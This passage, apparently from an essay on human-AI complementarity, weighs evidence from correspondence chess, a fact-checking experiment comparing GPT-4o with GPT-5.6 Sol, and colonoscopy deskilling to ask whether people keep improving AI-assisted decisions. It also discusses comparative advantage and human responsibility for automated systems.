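The first three rates come from Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*. Even the later wins are weak evidence of skill. According to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 2020 final, and 97% of the games without that player were draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes that the only ten wins in the 2022 final followed the death of a contestant, and that ten players shared the title. In the next year's report, Tani (2026) writes that 54% of the games in the 2024 final had finished, all in draws.

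The people may be contributing even when games end in draws. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so a person may find a better move and still get only half a point. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament that will test a finer scoring system for draws. This system could reveal smaller differences between players, but every player has engines, so the tournament won't compare a team with an engine alone.

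Jon Edwards, who won the 2020 final, gives an example of what people used to add to engines' analysis. In an earlier game, engines preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards chose a move that led to a winning ending, which was too far ahead for the engines of the time to evaluate. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) says that engines based on neural networks have since removed most such chances. The main chance left is slow maneuvering in positions where the pawns are fixed. Edwards tried this in the 2020 final, spending dozens of moves on a four-step plan, but the game was drawn.

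In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) credits human planning, rather than better computers, for winning the championship. The final can't settle whether this is right, because Edwards's computers didn't also compete on their own. The margin was also tiny, with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error.

### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

The fact-checking experiment allows a more direct estimate of what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on how accurate people were at each probability from GPT-4o to predict what would happen if the probabilities came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The prediction covers 5,000 statements and involved no new human participants.

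| AI | AI alone | People decide everything with AI advice | Best policy | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best policy still sends people about one statement in seven, but its gain over full automation is only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o (the table's rounded figures differ slightly). The gain per human decision falls too. With GPT-4o, people decide 455 of every 1,000 statements and add 23 correct answers, or one for every 20 decisions. With Sol, they decide 139 and add four, or one for every 35. Participants spent about 44 seconds on each uncertain statement. At that rate, one extra correct answer would take about 25 minutes of human work with Sol, up from about 15 with GPT-4o.

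Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because part of what the participants added came from web searches, which GPT-4o could not run but Sol can. The calculation assumes that people with a search engine will do as well as they did before, but they will probably do worse when Sol has already searched and is still unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share holds generally, Sol is truly wrong on only about 5% of statements, which leaves people less to correct. But Sol seemed to round its stated probabilities, and more precise ones might make it easier to choose which cases to give to people. Professional fact-checkers might also add more than these amateurs did.

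### Reasons to expect decline

A person can raise an AI's accuracy by at most its error rate, so a more accurate AI leaves less room for improvement. This argument is sound for a fixed task but weaker for a whole job, because people give a better AI harder work, on which it may fail as often as the old one did on easier work. A reviewer may also still be worth having to catch rare, disastrous errors.

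People also lose their advantage when organizations record knowledge that only people used to have. Web search raised Sol's accuracy by six points, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. But someone or something still has to collect each new fact, such as a patient's answer to a doctor's question.

Misusing advice reduces accuracy more as the advice improves. In the estimates above, people who decide every case with GPT-4o's help are 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. If they use Sol's advice the same way, they are 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone. This is a strong argument against asking people to approve every decision, but a weaker one against using people at all, because the best policy avoids most of the loss by giving them only the uncertain cases.

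Automation's speed is an advantage wherever delay does harm. Nickel notes that unattended engines save the time a person spends operating them and can use all of the opponent's thinking time. But time pressure can't explain the draws in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. More time helps a person only if they can find something the engine has missed.

### Losing the skill to check

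People may also get worse at the work they hand over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The centers introduced an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

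The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. It also covered only a few months before and after the change, which is too short to show whether the decline would continue or practice would reverse it. If the effect is real, doctors become less useful as a backup just as hospitals start relying on them as one.

Skill loss can also distort measurements of augmentation. Suppose a hospital's doctors score 80 before it adopts an AI. A year later, they score 82 with the AI and 74 without it. Comparing the two later scores suggests a gain of eight points, but the doctors' scores have risen by only two points since the hospital adopted the AI. To measure that change, the hospital needs a record of how the doctors performed before adoption.

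### Reasons the contribution could last

When a person has evidence the AI lacks, weighing that evidence ideally guarantees that the team will be at least as accurate as the AI, but not that it will be more accurate. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, a person has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, and it contradicts an AI that is 95% sure. The AI's odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so its answer is still 89% likely to be right. This person can improve decisions only where the AI's confidence is below 70%, and a better AI has fewer such cases.

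Evidence that is occasionally decisive, such as the professor's broken leg, remains useful however confident the AI is. People can also contribute more to numerical estimates, because a small piece of new evidence can improve an estimate without reversing it. If a hidden promotion moves sales up or down, an AI that accounts perfectly for everything else will still be wrong by the size of the promotion's effect. A manager who knows about the promotion adds as much to an otherwise perfect model as to a mediocre one.

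Another hope is that people will move to new tasks as AI masters the old ones. Some mathematicians, for example, have moved from finding proofs to explaining them. Correspondence chess is less encouraging. Players went from calculating moves to researching openings and then to long-term maneuvering, and they could add less in each new role. Chess has fixed rules, so it may understate how many new roles appear in an economy. But a new role offers lasting work only if AI takes longer to learn it than people do.

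Comparative advantage gives people a role even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing is scarce. Suppose that in an hour an AI can check 100 invoices or write 20 letters, and a person can check 10 invoices or write eight letters. If a firm needs eight letters and the AI writes them, it spends 24 minutes on them and has time to check only 60 invoices in that hour. If the person writes the letters, the AI can check 100 invoices.

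An hour of the person's work therefore saves the firm 24 minutes of computing. If the next AI is ten times as fast at both tasks, the person should still write the letters, but an hour of that work saves only 2.4 minutes. The firm can use comparative advantage to decide which task to give the person, but this doesn't ensure that the work is worth a living wage, or even the effort of checking it. The gain is also in the amount of work done, so it isn't evidence that people make any single decision more accurate.

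### Accuracy, goals and responsibility

When discussing why humans should stay involved, people often confuse three claims: that humans improve individual decisions, that they must set the goals, and that they should be responsible for the results. Only the first is about complementarity, and experiments can test it for a given task and AI.

Setting goals requires more than accurate prediction. The people running a screening program have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to find one more cancer. An AI could predict the consequences of each choice, or even what patients would prefer, but better predictions don't settle whose preferences should count. Similarly, chess engines can be adapted to any scoring system, but the players and their federation still have to decide what a draw should be worth.

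The case for human responsibility doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decisions. They estimate that in fact-checking, letting people decide everything with Sol's advice would produce 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than leaving it all to Sol. A society could reasonably accept this many extra errors for some decisions but not for others.

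Someone can be responsible for an AI system without approving each of its decisions. A hospital director can answer for an automated system by choosing its settings, checking samples of its decisions, compensating patients it harms and keeping the power to switch it off. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI decisions a day without time to examine them may be blamed for mistakes but has little control over them.
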